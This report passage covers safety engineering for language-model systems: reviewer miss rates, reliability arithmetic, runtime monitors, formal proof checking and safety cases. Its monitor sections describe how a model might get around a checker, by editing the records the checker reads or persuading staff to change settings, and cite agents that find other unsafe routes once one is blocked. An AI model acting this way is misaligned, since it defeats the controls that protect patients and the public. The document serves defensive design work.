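The benefit of marking doubtful outputs depends on how many of the errors are marked and how many errors reviewers miss in the marked and unmarked outputs. In an invented example, a model makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, and a display marks 1,000 outputs as doubtful. The marked outputs contain 160 of the errors, so 16% of them are wrong, which is enough to keep reviewers alert. The other 9,000 contain 40 errors, or fewer than one in 200. If reviewers miss 10% of the errors in the marked outputs and 60% in the rest, 40 errors get through. Without the display, reviewers who miss 30% of all errors would let 60 through.

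If the marked outputs contain only half of the errors, then at the same two miss rates reviewers miss 10 marked errors and 60 unmarked ones, 70 in total. The display has made the result worse because reviewers became less careful with unmarked outputs.

Unlike a score, a written critique gives a reason that the reviewer can check. But a critic trained on similar data may share the drafting model's mistakes, and the reviewer may be reassured when it flags nothing. Critics are particularly unreliable on missing information, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes.

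An integrator should therefore test the reviewer and the display together, and report the miss rate for marked and unmarked outputs separately.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Similarly, a team that uses a model to draft hazard analyses could do some analyses from scratch, then compare them with the model's drafts for the same systems. The comparison would also show whether the engineers can still find hazards that the model misses.

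Training can't cover faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted it to focus on general strategies rather than specific responses. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. The same irony applies to a reviewer who works only from a checklist of known model errors.

### How engineers estimate the reliability of a human check

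Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of human error for decades. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the study of which factors affect people's performance and how much their errors contribute to a system's overall risk. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Its final handbook, Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (NUREG/CR-1278), appeared in 1983.

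In THERP, the analyst divides a job into steps, arranges them in a tree that branches into success and failure, and assigns a probability to each branch. If a check has three steps, each with a 5% chance of failure, and all three must succeed, the check fails with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

SPAR-H, a later and simpler method, starts from a standard figure and adjusts it. Kelly and Boring reproduce its worksheets. For a diagnosis under normal conditions, the probability of failure is 0.01. The analyst multiplies this by a factor for each condition that is better or worse than normal:

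| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| Barely enough time (about two-thirds of normal) | 10 |
| Extra time (up to twice normal, and more than 30 minutes) | 0.1 |
| Highly complex task | 5 |
| Little experience or training | 10 |
| Incomplete procedures | 20 |
| Missing or misleading displays | 50 |

A crew with barely enough time for a highly complex diagnosis would have a failure probability of 0.01 × 10 × 5, or 50%. With extra time, it would fall to 0.5%. Time alone changes the estimate a hundredfold, which is a reason for concern about shortening reviews to save money.

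These numbers describe reactor crews responding to events in a plant. An analyst has little reason to apply the 1% starting figure to people reviewing a model's text, since doctors editing drafted messages missed about two-thirds of the planted errors. HRA is still useful for finding the conditions that matter most, but the integrator needs to measure its own starting figure.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

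Adding a second reviewer should reduce the number of missed errors. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) found that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence that they work. They cite a systematic review that found too little evidence to support or reject double-checking medicines before nurses give them to patients. Their consultancy helped a British nuclear operator review its safety-critical checks after operating experience had linked many human failures to checking. Staff there checked out of habit with little real examination of the work, assumed that the other person would spot any error, and were reluctant to challenge someone senior.

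Watson and Sides also explain how task design can destroy the independence of a check. If the first person tells the second what to expect, the second may see what they expect and miss the error. One definition of independent verification in their paper requires the checker to be separated from the original action by time and distance. A colleague's glance at the screen before the first reviewer clicks "approve" does not meet that definition.

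THERP has formulas for this problem. Let *k* be the probability that the second reviewer misses an error when working independently. If the first reviewer has already missed it, the probability rises with the degree of dependence between them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, list the five levels. The last column applies them to a reviewer who would miss 30% of errors independently:

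| Dependence | Probability that the second reviewer also misses | If *k* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 30% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 33.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 40% |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 65% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

All five follow from one expression, *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The analyst chooses a level by judging how closely the tasks are related and how near they are in place and time.

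Yang and Park point out that the values of *a* had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park estimated *a* from errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. Their eight example pairs of actions gave values from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. But for each pair, both actions failed in only one or two of the 12 to 16 trials, so the individual values are very uncertain. A pair with no joint failures would have given an estimate of zero, so the examples don't show that dependence is usually this strong.

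The students' results suggest that dependence was weaker when the two actions used different parts of the display. If that holds for reviewers, giving the second reviewer a different view of the evidence might also reduce dependence.

With a newer model from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts assess how the first failure changes the situation for the next person. If two people review a document in turn, an analyst would consider that the second sees the first reviewer's signature, expects no errors, and may have less time before the deadline.

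Reviewers who never communicate can also miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose a model makes 200 errors. Every reviewer catches the 100 obvious ones and misses 60% of the rest. The first reviewer therefore misses 60 errors, or 30% of the total. A second reviewer, working alone, misses 60% of those 60, which leaves 36. Assuming that the second reviewer independently misses 30% of them would give an estimate of only 18. A second reviewer with different expertise is likely to help more than one with the same expertise as the first.

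### The tenfold credit for an operator

The process industries have a rule of thumb for how much a safety argument may rely on a person. Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each safeguard fails. According to the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the analyst then compares the resulting event frequency with a target.

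Suppose a tank would overfill once in ten years without safeguards. An operator fails to respond to one in ten alarms, and a separate shut-off valve fails once in 100 demands. Multiplying these rates gives about one overflow in 10,000 years, but the calculation is valid only if the safeguards are independent. If a faulty level sensor both causes the overfill and silences the alarm, the operator earns no credit.

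Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, set out when an operator's response may count as a safeguard with a failure probability of 0.1, which means a tenfold reduction in risk. They accept this value on expert judgement alone if:

- the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act
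- written criteria and instructions say when and how to respond
- the response does not depend on several people
- the operator can see whether the action worked

If any of these is missing, the site has to support the value with calculations or its own data. In every case, it has to train every operator who might respond, including those who cover holidays and illness. It also has to keep evidence that the response works, such as drill results, and audit the arrangements.

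Bridges and colleagues also require the person to be independent of the cause. An operator who made the original mistake can't earn credit for correcting it, because whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue or a misunderstanding, may still be present.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets a threshold at the same value. An alarm with an operator's response counts as a low-integrity function if the safety argument claims that it reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. If the claim is larger, the whole chain, from the sensor to the operator's action, counts as a safety instrumented system and has to meet the much stricter standard BS EN 61511. HSE does not set a value for the operator's own reliability.

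A person reviewing a model's output would struggle to qualify for the tenfold credit. The operator in LOPA responds to an alarm, but a reviewer usually gets no signal that a particular output is wrong. Written criteria for the check are possible for a drug dose but difficult for a summary. A reviewer who approves a faulty draft may also never get feedback that it was wrong. Independence is doubtful if the reviewer wrote the prompt. For example, an engineer who forgot to ask the model about maintenance staff may not notice that the hazard list omits them.

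People may not respond even to a real alarm. In a November 1992 accident that Kelly and Boring also include, a radiation alarm flashed in a treatment room while staff were trying to insert a radioactive source into a patient. A doctor and three technologists knew about the alarm but believed the monitor was faulty and reset it. Nobody used the portable meter that would have shown whether the alarm was real. The source stayed in the patient's body for almost four days, and the NRC's medical consultant judged the radiation a probable contributing cause of her death. Bridges and colleagues want each alarm to have a guide that includes a step for deciding whether it is real.

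Without a tenfold allowance, the credit depends on the reviewer's measured miss rate, *m*. Review reduces the risk by a factor of 1/*m*, so a reviewer who misses two-thirds of the errors reduces it by a factor of 1.5, and one who misses 30% reduces it by a factor of 3.3.

### Ten thousand outputs: an illustration

The following numbers are invented. A company uses a model to produce 10,000 outputs a year. Of these, 2% are wrong, and every wrong output that passes review is dangerous. Each reviewer working independently misses 30% of the errors. In the last row, a new model makes one-tenth as many errors, but the reviewer's miss rate doubles to 60%.

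| Arrangement | Wrong outputs | Share missed | Errors that get through | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 100% | 200 | 2.3 × 10⁻² |
| One reviewer | 200 | 30% | 60 | 6.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Two, independent | 200 | 9% | 18 | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Two, moderate dependence | 200 | 12% | 24 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Two, high dependence | 200 | 19.5% | 39 | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Better model, one reviewer | 20 | 60% | 12 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |

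The better model with one reviewer has the fewest errors. But it improves on the old model with one reviewer by a factor of five rather than ten, because the reviewer now catches a smaller share of the errors. The risk reduction the company can credit to the review has fallen from a factor of 3.3 to 1.7.

The hourly SIL limits apply because the company uses its model more than once an hour. The per-demand limits are for functions needed no more than about once a year. The company therefore can't use them to claim SIL 2 for every arrangement with a reviewer, even though sixty errors in 10,000 outputs (0.6%) and twelve (0.12%) both lie between the SIL 2 limits of 0.1% and 1% per demand.

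SIL 1, the lowest level, allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years. The company's best arrangement results in 12 a year, almost 140 times that limit.

The review can also be assessed as a safeguard in its own right, with each wrong output counted as a demand and each miss as a failure. SIL 1 then requires a miss rate below 10%. One reviewer does not meet this limit, and two fully independent reviewers just meet it, at 9%. With even low dependence between them, the pair misses 10.05% and fails. This comparison is also generous to the review, because the limits assume one demand a year and here there are 200.

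The company could argue that most of the errors are harmless. If only one in 100 is dangerous, the better model with one reviewer produces about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, slightly above the SIL 1 limit. The company would need evidence for that proportion, and evidence that its reviewers miss dangerous errors no more often than harmless ones. Since dangerous errors would appear only about once in 50,000 outputs, the experiments on rare targets suggest that reviewers would miss them more often.

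## Can a system be designed so that its safety does not depend on the model?

A language model and its reviewers may together fall far short of SIL 1, and better reviewing will not always close the gap. The integrator can instead design the product so that a separate safety function prevents the model's errors from causing harm. Engineers build this function from conventional hardware and software and certify it in the usual way.

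Chemical plants have worked like this for decades. A large control system runs the process, and a separate shutdown system closes a valve if the pressure gets too high. The shutdown system does this whatever made the pressure rise, so engineers can keep it small and check it thoroughly. The infusion pump with a general-purpose operating system behind its touchscreen used the same approach, with a separate controller running the motor.

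With a language model, the separate component is usually a runtime monitor, which checks outputs or actions during operation and blocks unsafe ones. If the model issues *u* unsafe commands an hour and the monitor lets a share *q* of them through, the rate of unsafe actions is

*r* = *u* × *q*

If a model issues one unsafe command every 100 hours and its monitor malfunctions on one in 10,000 of those commands, unsafe actions occur 10⁻⁶ times an hour, a tenth of the SIL 1 limit. But if the monitor's rules recognise only 99% of the unsafe commands, the rate is about 10⁻⁴ an hour, ten times the limit, even if the monitor never malfunctions. Engineers know how to build a reliable monitor, but writing rules that cover every unsafe command is often harder.

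### A monitor with a simple fallback

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, a well-known version of this design. It pairs a complex controller that nobody fully trusts with a simple one that engineers have checked thoroughly. ASTM F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses a similar arrangement.

Imagine a warehouse truck that takes its driving commands from a language model. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

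1. The monitor reads the model's latest command and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. It calculates where the truck would be if it obeyed the command until the next check.
3. It works out whether the fallback controller could still stop the truck safely from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over and brakes.

The truck can stop in time if its distance from the obstacle, *d*, satisfies

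*d* > *v*τ + *v*² / (2*b*)

where *v* is its top speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act and *b* is its deceleration. At 2 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the truck needs 2.4 metres. A monitor that waited until the obstacle was one metre away would recognise the danger correctly and still be too late.

The formula does not include the model's response time. If the model takes 105 seconds to answer, as one did in the test of spoken commands to a car, the truck may stop but it won't hit anything. The safety argument has to cover the distance sensor, the monitor, the fallback controller and the brakes, but not the model.

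Blocking a command helps only if the system can then reach a safe state. A car may have to keep working for a few tens of seconds while it pulls over, whereas a ship may need several days to reach port, according to a University of York article on human control of autonomous systems. The ship could also stay where it is and wait for rescue. A fallback controller that has to navigate a ship for days would be complex and therefore much harder to certify. Even stopping can endanger other people. The City of San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

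The monitor also needs reliable information. An unmanned aircraft can use conventional satellite navigation to check that it is inside its permitted airspace, and conventional guidance to turn back if it isn't. A self-driving car has no simple source for the position of every pedestrian.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that relied on the same software would have checked the car's actions against the same faulty data.

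Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the system's task. For example, a shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need machine learning to recognise cyclists.

### A menu of approved actions

Another design lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions that engineers have approved. Software can enforce the list by setting the probability of every token that would not continue an approved action to zero before it draws the next token.

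The list alone isn't enough, because an action that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in another. A lane change to the left is safe only if the lane is clear. Conventional code therefore has to work out which actions are available at each moment. If *A*(*s*) is the set of actions available in situation *s*, engineers have to show that

every action in *A*(*s*) is safe in *s*, for every situation *s* that can arise

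If they succeed, the system stays safe even if the model picks actions at random or an attacker picks them. This is a good test of any such design. Talk2Drive, the voice-control system for cars, also had its models choose from a set of scripts, but it selected a lane change after receiving an empty transcript. To pass this test, it would have needed a separate check that the lane was clear.

A menu also does not help when the model fails to act. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the request to stop the car, and a longer list of scripts would not have changed that. The passenger needs a brake pedal or stop button that works without the model.

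Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a strict version of this design on a computer's file system. The model could only propose actions in a fixed format. A small program then used a proof checker to check whether each action met its stated conditions, and the action went ahead only if the program allowed it. When Koomullil inserted unsafe actions, the program blocked 67% of them, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. It did not block any legitimate deletions.

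The target was 95%. The proof checker worked correctly, but a third of the unsafe actions got through because the conditions did not cover them. Engineers could use the log to find and repair the incomplete conditions, but only after an unsafe action had exposed the gap. The result comes from a company's preprint and one controlled setting, so the percentages may not apply to other systems.

### Limits on a proposed infusion rate

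Many safety-critical outputs are numbers, which a checker can compare with a limit. In a hypothetical example, a model reads a patient's notes and proposes how fast a pump should deliver a painkiller. The drug's concentration, *C*, is 1 mg per millilitre, and the patient's weight, *w*, is 70 kg. The hospital allows at most 0.05 mg per kilogram per hour.

A certified checker receives the proposed rate, *R*, in millilitres per hour. It reads the concentration from the barcode on the bag and the weight from the bedside scale, then calculates the dose:

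*D* = *R* × *C* / *w*

The highest permitted rate for this patient is 3.5 ml per hour. The right rate is 1.4.

| What the model proposes | Dose (mg/kg per hour) | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 ml per hour | 0.02 | Accept |
| 14 ml per hour, after a slip of the decimal point | 0.2 | Reject |
| "A low rate", with no number | None | Reject |
| 2.8 ml per hour, twice the right rate | 0.04 | Accept |
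| 1.4 ml per hour, although the patient has just had a sedative | 0.02 | Accept |
| 0 ml per hour, although the patient is in severe pain | 0 | Accept |

The checker works correctly in every row, but the last three proposals could still harm the patient. In the fifth row, the number would be right for most people of this weight, but it is wrong for this patient because the model did not account for a fact in the notes that the checker does not receive.

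It also matters where the checker gets the patient's weight. If the model had read the chart of another patient, who weighed 70 kg, and the real patient weighed 35 kg, a rate of 2.8 ml per hour would give the real patient 0.08 mg per kilogram. A checker using the correct weight would reject that rate, but one that took the weight from the model's summary would calculate 0.04 mg per kilogram and accept the rate.

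Engineers could add a limit on how quickly the rate may change. If the rate can rise by at most 50% each hour, the pump will reject a jump from 1.4 to 2.8. But the model can still raise the rate to 2.1 after one hour and 3.15 after two, so the pump also needs a limit on the total dose over a longer period.

Tighter limits would catch more errors but also block some correct treatment. If this patient's safe range is 1 to 2 ml per hour, about 71% of the permitted range is unsafe for them. Lowering the maximum to 2 would remove most of the unsafe range, but another patient of the same weight who has built up a tolerance may need 3. Nurses would then have to override the limit regularly, and might start doing so out of habit.

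A better addition might be a sensor that stops the pump when the patient's breathing slows. It responds to the effect of a wrong rate, whatever caused the error. The integrator would have to show that the sensor reacts early enough, because the drug already in the patient's blood keeps working after the pump stops.

The integrator can therefore certify that the pump will not exceed 0.05 mg per kilogram per hour, but not that the patient will receive the right dose. Whether the dose is right still depends on the model, or on a nurse who checks the model's proposal and sometimes misses an error.

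### Keeping the model away from the safety function

All these designs assume that the model cannot get around the checker. Running the two on separate processors helps, but engineers also have to trace every route by which the model could affect the outcome. If the checker takes the patient's weight from hospital records that the model can edit, the model can raise the limit by changing the recorded weight. A model that drafts messages to staff could also persuade a technician to change the setting.

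The model and the checker must not share a cause of failure. The checker needs its own sensor readings and a power supply that keeps working when the model's computer fails. If a language model helped write the checker's code, that code has to go through full verification like any other.

Even a checker with no way around it may judge each action separately and miss a danger in the sequence. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of language models that carry out tasks by using tools. They measure success by the share of tasks that the model completes both safely and correctly:

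safe success rate = tasks completed safely and correctly / all tasks

In one study of transactional tasks, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the models completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. The models often found another unsafe route after a monitor blocked the first. In a study of household robots, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%.

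A monitor with a memory can enforce some rules about sequences, such as requiring a user to log in before the system reads any data, but someone has to think of each rule. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees in the literature cover only single steps or short sequences, and that no approach is sound, complete, scalable, tied to real-world meaning and useful all at once. They also rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very low certainty, so the percentages could change substantially with further studies.

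For an integrator, the 5% figure mainly raises a concern about usefulness. A warehouse truck that doesn't do most of its jobs is safe, but the warehouse's operators will soon replace it or switch off the monitor.

### Code and proofs that a machine can check

A separate checker can also work when engineers use the model to draft part of another system. The most reliable checkers are those for mathematical proofs, because they only have to confirm that each step follows a fixed rule.

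To prove something about a program, engineers first specify in a formal language what it must do. A tool then turns the program and this specification into mathematical statements called proof obligations. If all of them are true, the program meets its specification. People used to write most of the proofs by hand. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 22 person-years.

*Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoRocq, a system that appeared in November 2025 and uses a language model to write such proofs. The model proposes a step, and Rocq, an established proof assistant, reports what remains to be proved or why the step failed. The model can also search Rocq's library for useful facts. At the end, Rocq's small trusted core checks the whole proof.

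One obligation in the tests of AutoRocq required showing that if a whole number is from −9 to 10 and its square is at least 100, the number must be 10. AutoRocq found a proof in under three minutes, compared with 20 minutes for an expert, although 48 of its 59 attempted steps failed. The failed steps did not make the result less reliable, because Rocq rejected them. This is a great advantage over a drafted hazard list, where a reviewer may accept a bad entry.

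AutoRocq proved 824 of 1,717 mathematical statements (48.0%) and 198 of 641 statements about real C programs (30.9%). The 641 statements came from 131 programs, about five each on average, and a program remains unverified until someone has proved every statement about it. AutoRocq therefore leaves a lot of work for people. It used GPT-4.1, and the same method would probably do better with a newer model.

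*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a pipeline that translates the model's Java code into three formal descriptions and checks each one with a different tool. If a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction and the model tries again.

Tests reported in June 2026 covered the controllers of a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The tests used Claude Opus 4.8.

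| Condition | Runs that passed every check |
|---|---|
| One attempt, without feedback | 0 of 30 |
| Repeated attempts, with feedback only from compiling and translating the code | 0 of 15 |
| Repeated attempts, with feedback from the formal checks as well | 15 of 15 |

The successful runs needed only two or three attempts. The middle row shows that code can compile and translate cleanly and still fail a formal check. The three checking tools also caught different faults. For the chemical robot, only one of them flagged a final state that had no defined way to continue.

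### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it can miss an error in the specification itself. Suppose a specification says that an alarm must sound whenever the pressure exceeds 10 bar. A program that sounds the alarm all the time meets this specification. A program that sounds it only above 10 bar does too, but if the vessel can withstand only 8 bar, that program is dangerous because the alarm sounds too late.

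Wei and colleagues found that early versions of FORGE sometimes produced proof obligations that were trivially true, so the checking tools reported success without proving anything. They rewrote that part of FORGE and added a test for empty obligations.

FORGE derives some of its specifications from the Java code that the model wrote, so a specification could repeat the model's mistake. If a robot is required to turn half a metre from an obstacle and the model writes five centimetres, the specification could also contain five centimetres, and the code could pass the check. FORGE also links each requirement to the code that implements it, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only whether some code exists for the requirement, not whether it is correct.

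If a language model writes the specification, the system's safety still depends on the model. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated ordinary English into a formal language for planning tasks, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Koomullil distinguishes between checking that an output meets a stated specification and checking that it is right about the world, and attempts only the first.

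The tools that connect the program to the proof can also introduce errors. Rocq's core is small and many people have examined it, but FORGE depends on roughly 9,000 lines of translation scripts. The longest program in its tests had 618 lines. If a script misinterprets the Java code, the tools may prove something about a different program. Wei and colleagues have not qualified these scripts under DO-178C or IEC 61508, and they say an engineer should review the resulting evidence.

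Language models are still best suited to safety engineering when a machine can check their output. A supplement to DO-178C recognises formal methods as a form of verification, and the integrator can qualify a proof checker because it is a fixed program with a precise task. The model itself then needs no qualification. People still have to write and validate the specification, but it may be only a page long even if the code runs to thousands of lines. They should write it before they see the model's code.

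### What counts as a guardrail?

AI companies often call their protective measures "guardrails". The word covers a model's trained tendency to refuse some requests, an instruction in the prompt, a filter on the output, and sometimes a separate monitor. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) suggests that this view of risk control may be too simple, and proposes using safety engineering to develop more specific strategies, especially for general-purpose AI.

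The guardrail metaphor can mislead. A road guardrail is a steel barrier that engineers have tested with vehicles of known weight and speed and installed at a bend where they expect accidents. It works the same way whatever the driver intends. An instruction telling a model never to exceed the maximum dose is more like a sign asking drivers to slow down, because it works only if the model follows it.

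Safety engineers already rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls, from the most dependable to the least. It was developed for hazards at work, but it fits the infusion pump fairly well:

| Control | In the infusion pump | What the patient's safety depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | The model writes the shift report and never proposes a rate | The model has no effect on the flow |
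| Substitute something safer | An ordinary program calculates the rate | The formula and the data it uses |
| Engineering control | A separate checker enforces limits | The checker, and how well the limits fit the patient |
| Administrative control | A nurse confirms each rate by a written procedure | How often the nurse misses an error |
| Protect the person exposed | Staff keep an antidote at the bedside | How soon they notice the overdose |

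The top two rows usually get too little attention. If a formula can calculate the right rate, the integrator has little reason to use a language model for the calculation and build a checker to contain it. The model may still be useful for finding relevant notes or explaining the result.

### Language models as guards

Conventional rules work poorly on free text, so many developers use a second language model to judge the output of the first. The second model can spot problems that no keyword filter would catch, and it needs little engineering work, but it has serious weaknesses as a safety function.

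One is that the two models may make the same errors, as McDermid and colleagues warn. Engineers allow for shared causes with a factor β, the share of one component's failures that also affect the other. The chance that both fail is then roughly

β × *p*

where *p* is the failure probability of one model. If each model fails once in 10,000 requests and β is only 1%, both fail once in a million requests, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Two models that learned from similar text may have a much higher β. An attacker can also make the failures coincide, because text that misleads the first model may contain instructions for the second.

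The other weakness is that the guard is not certified. The design was supposed to move the safety function out of the language model and into a component that engineers can certify. If the guard is also a language model, it too lacks a specification and development records, and the integrator has to justify it at the integrity level that the first model could not meet.

In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, a proposal for future research, Ferrando (2025) suggests a more modest role for the language model. It could help engineers draft a monitor's rules, or it could predict that a situation is about to become dangerous. Formal methods would still enforce the rules, and the monitor would ignore the model's predictions whenever they proved unreliable. Ferrando also warns that a language model may be too slow for cars or medical robots.

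An integrator can follow the same principle by letting a second model block an action but never approve one that the certified checker has rejected. The second model may then catch more errors without weakening the certified limits. But it could also block an action that the patient urgently needs, so the fallback must be safe in that case too.

### Where the approach stops working

A separate safety function that checks a language model's outputs can protect people if engineers can define in advance which outputs are unsafe, using things the function can measure for itself. The function also has to decide in time, and the system needs a safe state to fall back on. Limits on speed, pressure, position and dose often meet these conditions.

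The approach fails when safety depends on what a text means or leaves out. A simple check can still catch some omissions. If a hospital stores a patient's allergies in a database, a checker can reject any summary of the patient's notes that omits one, because someone has already recorded the allergies in a form that software can compare. But no database lists everything else in 300 pages of notes that a doctor might need to know, or every hazard of a new machine.

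Advice is just as difficult to check. Suppose a patient describes chest pain, and a model replies that it sounds like indigestion and recommends rest. A checker that looks only for forbidden words and out-of-range numbers would pass this reply. A checker that could recognise the danger would have to understand the symptoms at least as well as the model should have, so it would be as hard to certify as the model.

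## How is the safety case argued, and how is it kept valid when the model changes?

Testing, human review and protective design can each reduce the harm from a language model's errors, but an integrator seldom has enough evidence to rely on just one. The integrator can combine them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

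*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing followed, each after fatal accidents. The regulator sets a goal, and the company decides how to meet it and argues that it has done so. This suits new technology, for which detailed rules may not exist yet, but it also gives the company more room to make a weak argument.

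### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case for the leak alarm at a chemical plant might include:

- **Claim:** The model misses at most 1% of reported gas leaks.
- **Context:** The claim covers one frozen version of the model, at this plant, reading operators' log entries.
- **Evidence:** The model raised the alarm in all 300 tests.
- **Argument:** The tests are a fair sample of real reports, so a model that missed more than 1% would probably have failed at least one.
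- **Defeater:** New contractors may describe leaks in shorthand that the tests did not include.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Some defeaters are evidence against the claim itself, such as a leak the model missed. Others invalidate the evidence for the claim. For example, if the test reports were in the model's training data, the claim may still be true, but the tests no longer support it.

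Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have looked hard for defeaters and no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. They also want other people to challenge the case.

Teams sometimes leave out the argument that connects their evidence to their safety claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template that links evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Without a connecting argument, an assessor can't tell why test results should justify such a broad claim.

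### York's BIG argument

Habli and colleagues, most of them at the University of York, propose a general structure for AI safety cases called the BIG argument. The letters stand for balanced, integrated and grounded. The authors of a case weigh safety against values such as privacy and fairness, connect the social and technical evidence, and base the whole on established safety engineering. The structure has four modules, and an integrator that uses a closed model can complete some of them better than others:

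| Module | What the case has to show | What the integrator of a closed model can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits and remaining risks fall fairly on the people affected | Most of it |
| System safety | The whole system stays safe both inside and outside its intended operating conditions | Most of it |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets requirements derived from the hazards, and its data, training and tests are suitable | The requirements and tests, but not the original data or training |
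| General-purpose model | Dangerous capabilities are absent or under control | Little beyond what the provider publishes |

One of their examples shows a fix that an integrator without access to training could not make. A research team trained a model to recommend doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The team identified sudden changes in dose as a hazard. Its model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The team then retrained the model with a penalty for sudden changes and with information about the previous dose, and the model's rate fell to 8%.

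The team could trace a danger to the patient to a term in the training formula. An integrator of a closed general-purpose model could find the same hazard and measure the same 35%, but could not retrain the model this way. The integrator would have to change the prompt, limit the dose with separate software or choose another model.

*What's Your Context* extends the BIG argument to integrators in this position. The argument's general-purpose module is still its least developed part. Habli and colleagues say research on safety arguments for general-purpose models is at an early stage and has not yet had independent scrutiny.

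### The dependability approach

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three ways of making a system dependable. Engineers can avoid faults through rigorous development, tolerate them by catching errors before they cause a failure, or manage failures so that they do little harm and the system recovers. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that nobody can currently understand AI systems such as language models well enough to rule out faults, so the safety case has to rely mainly on tolerating faults and managing failures.

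They compare this with older methods for using off-the-shelf software in critical systems. In the purest version, the integrator gives the model no credit for behaving well. For the sepsis model, the integrator could leave the training alone and add a conventional checker that rejects large jumps in dose. At the other extreme, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, developers claim full credit for the model's training and internal guardrails. Many cases will fall between the two, and the integrator should state how much credit it claims.

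*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides conventional assurance into eight steps. The integrator has to carry out the first five, from describing the environment to checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, because the provider of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it.

The integrator's steps are the most error-prone even in conventional engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify the system against its requirements. They attribute the failures to the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. An integrator with a model's complete development records could still make this kind of mistake.

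The two approaches are compatible. An integrator could organise its case with the BIG modules, take almost no credit in the general-purpose module, and make up for this with protection in the system safety module. Bloomfield and Rushby would also like providers to offer programming "hooks" where integrators can attach their own checks. They fear that as models improve, integrators will trust them more and remove external checks.

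### A case can defend a decision already made

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, but a later review found that preparing it had become a paperwork exercise. Many involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

The same can happen with a language model. If a company has already announced a product, the people writing its safety case have a strong reason to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety". They criticise AI developers for arguing that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong, and contrast this with aerospace, where safety depends on engineering decisions throughout development.

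An integrator of a closed model can't fully answer that criticism, because it had no say in how the provider built the model. But it can start the safety case before choosing a model, while the hazard analysis can still lead it to use ordinary software instead. It can also record in advance which test results would stop the project, and pay a separate team to look for defeaters.

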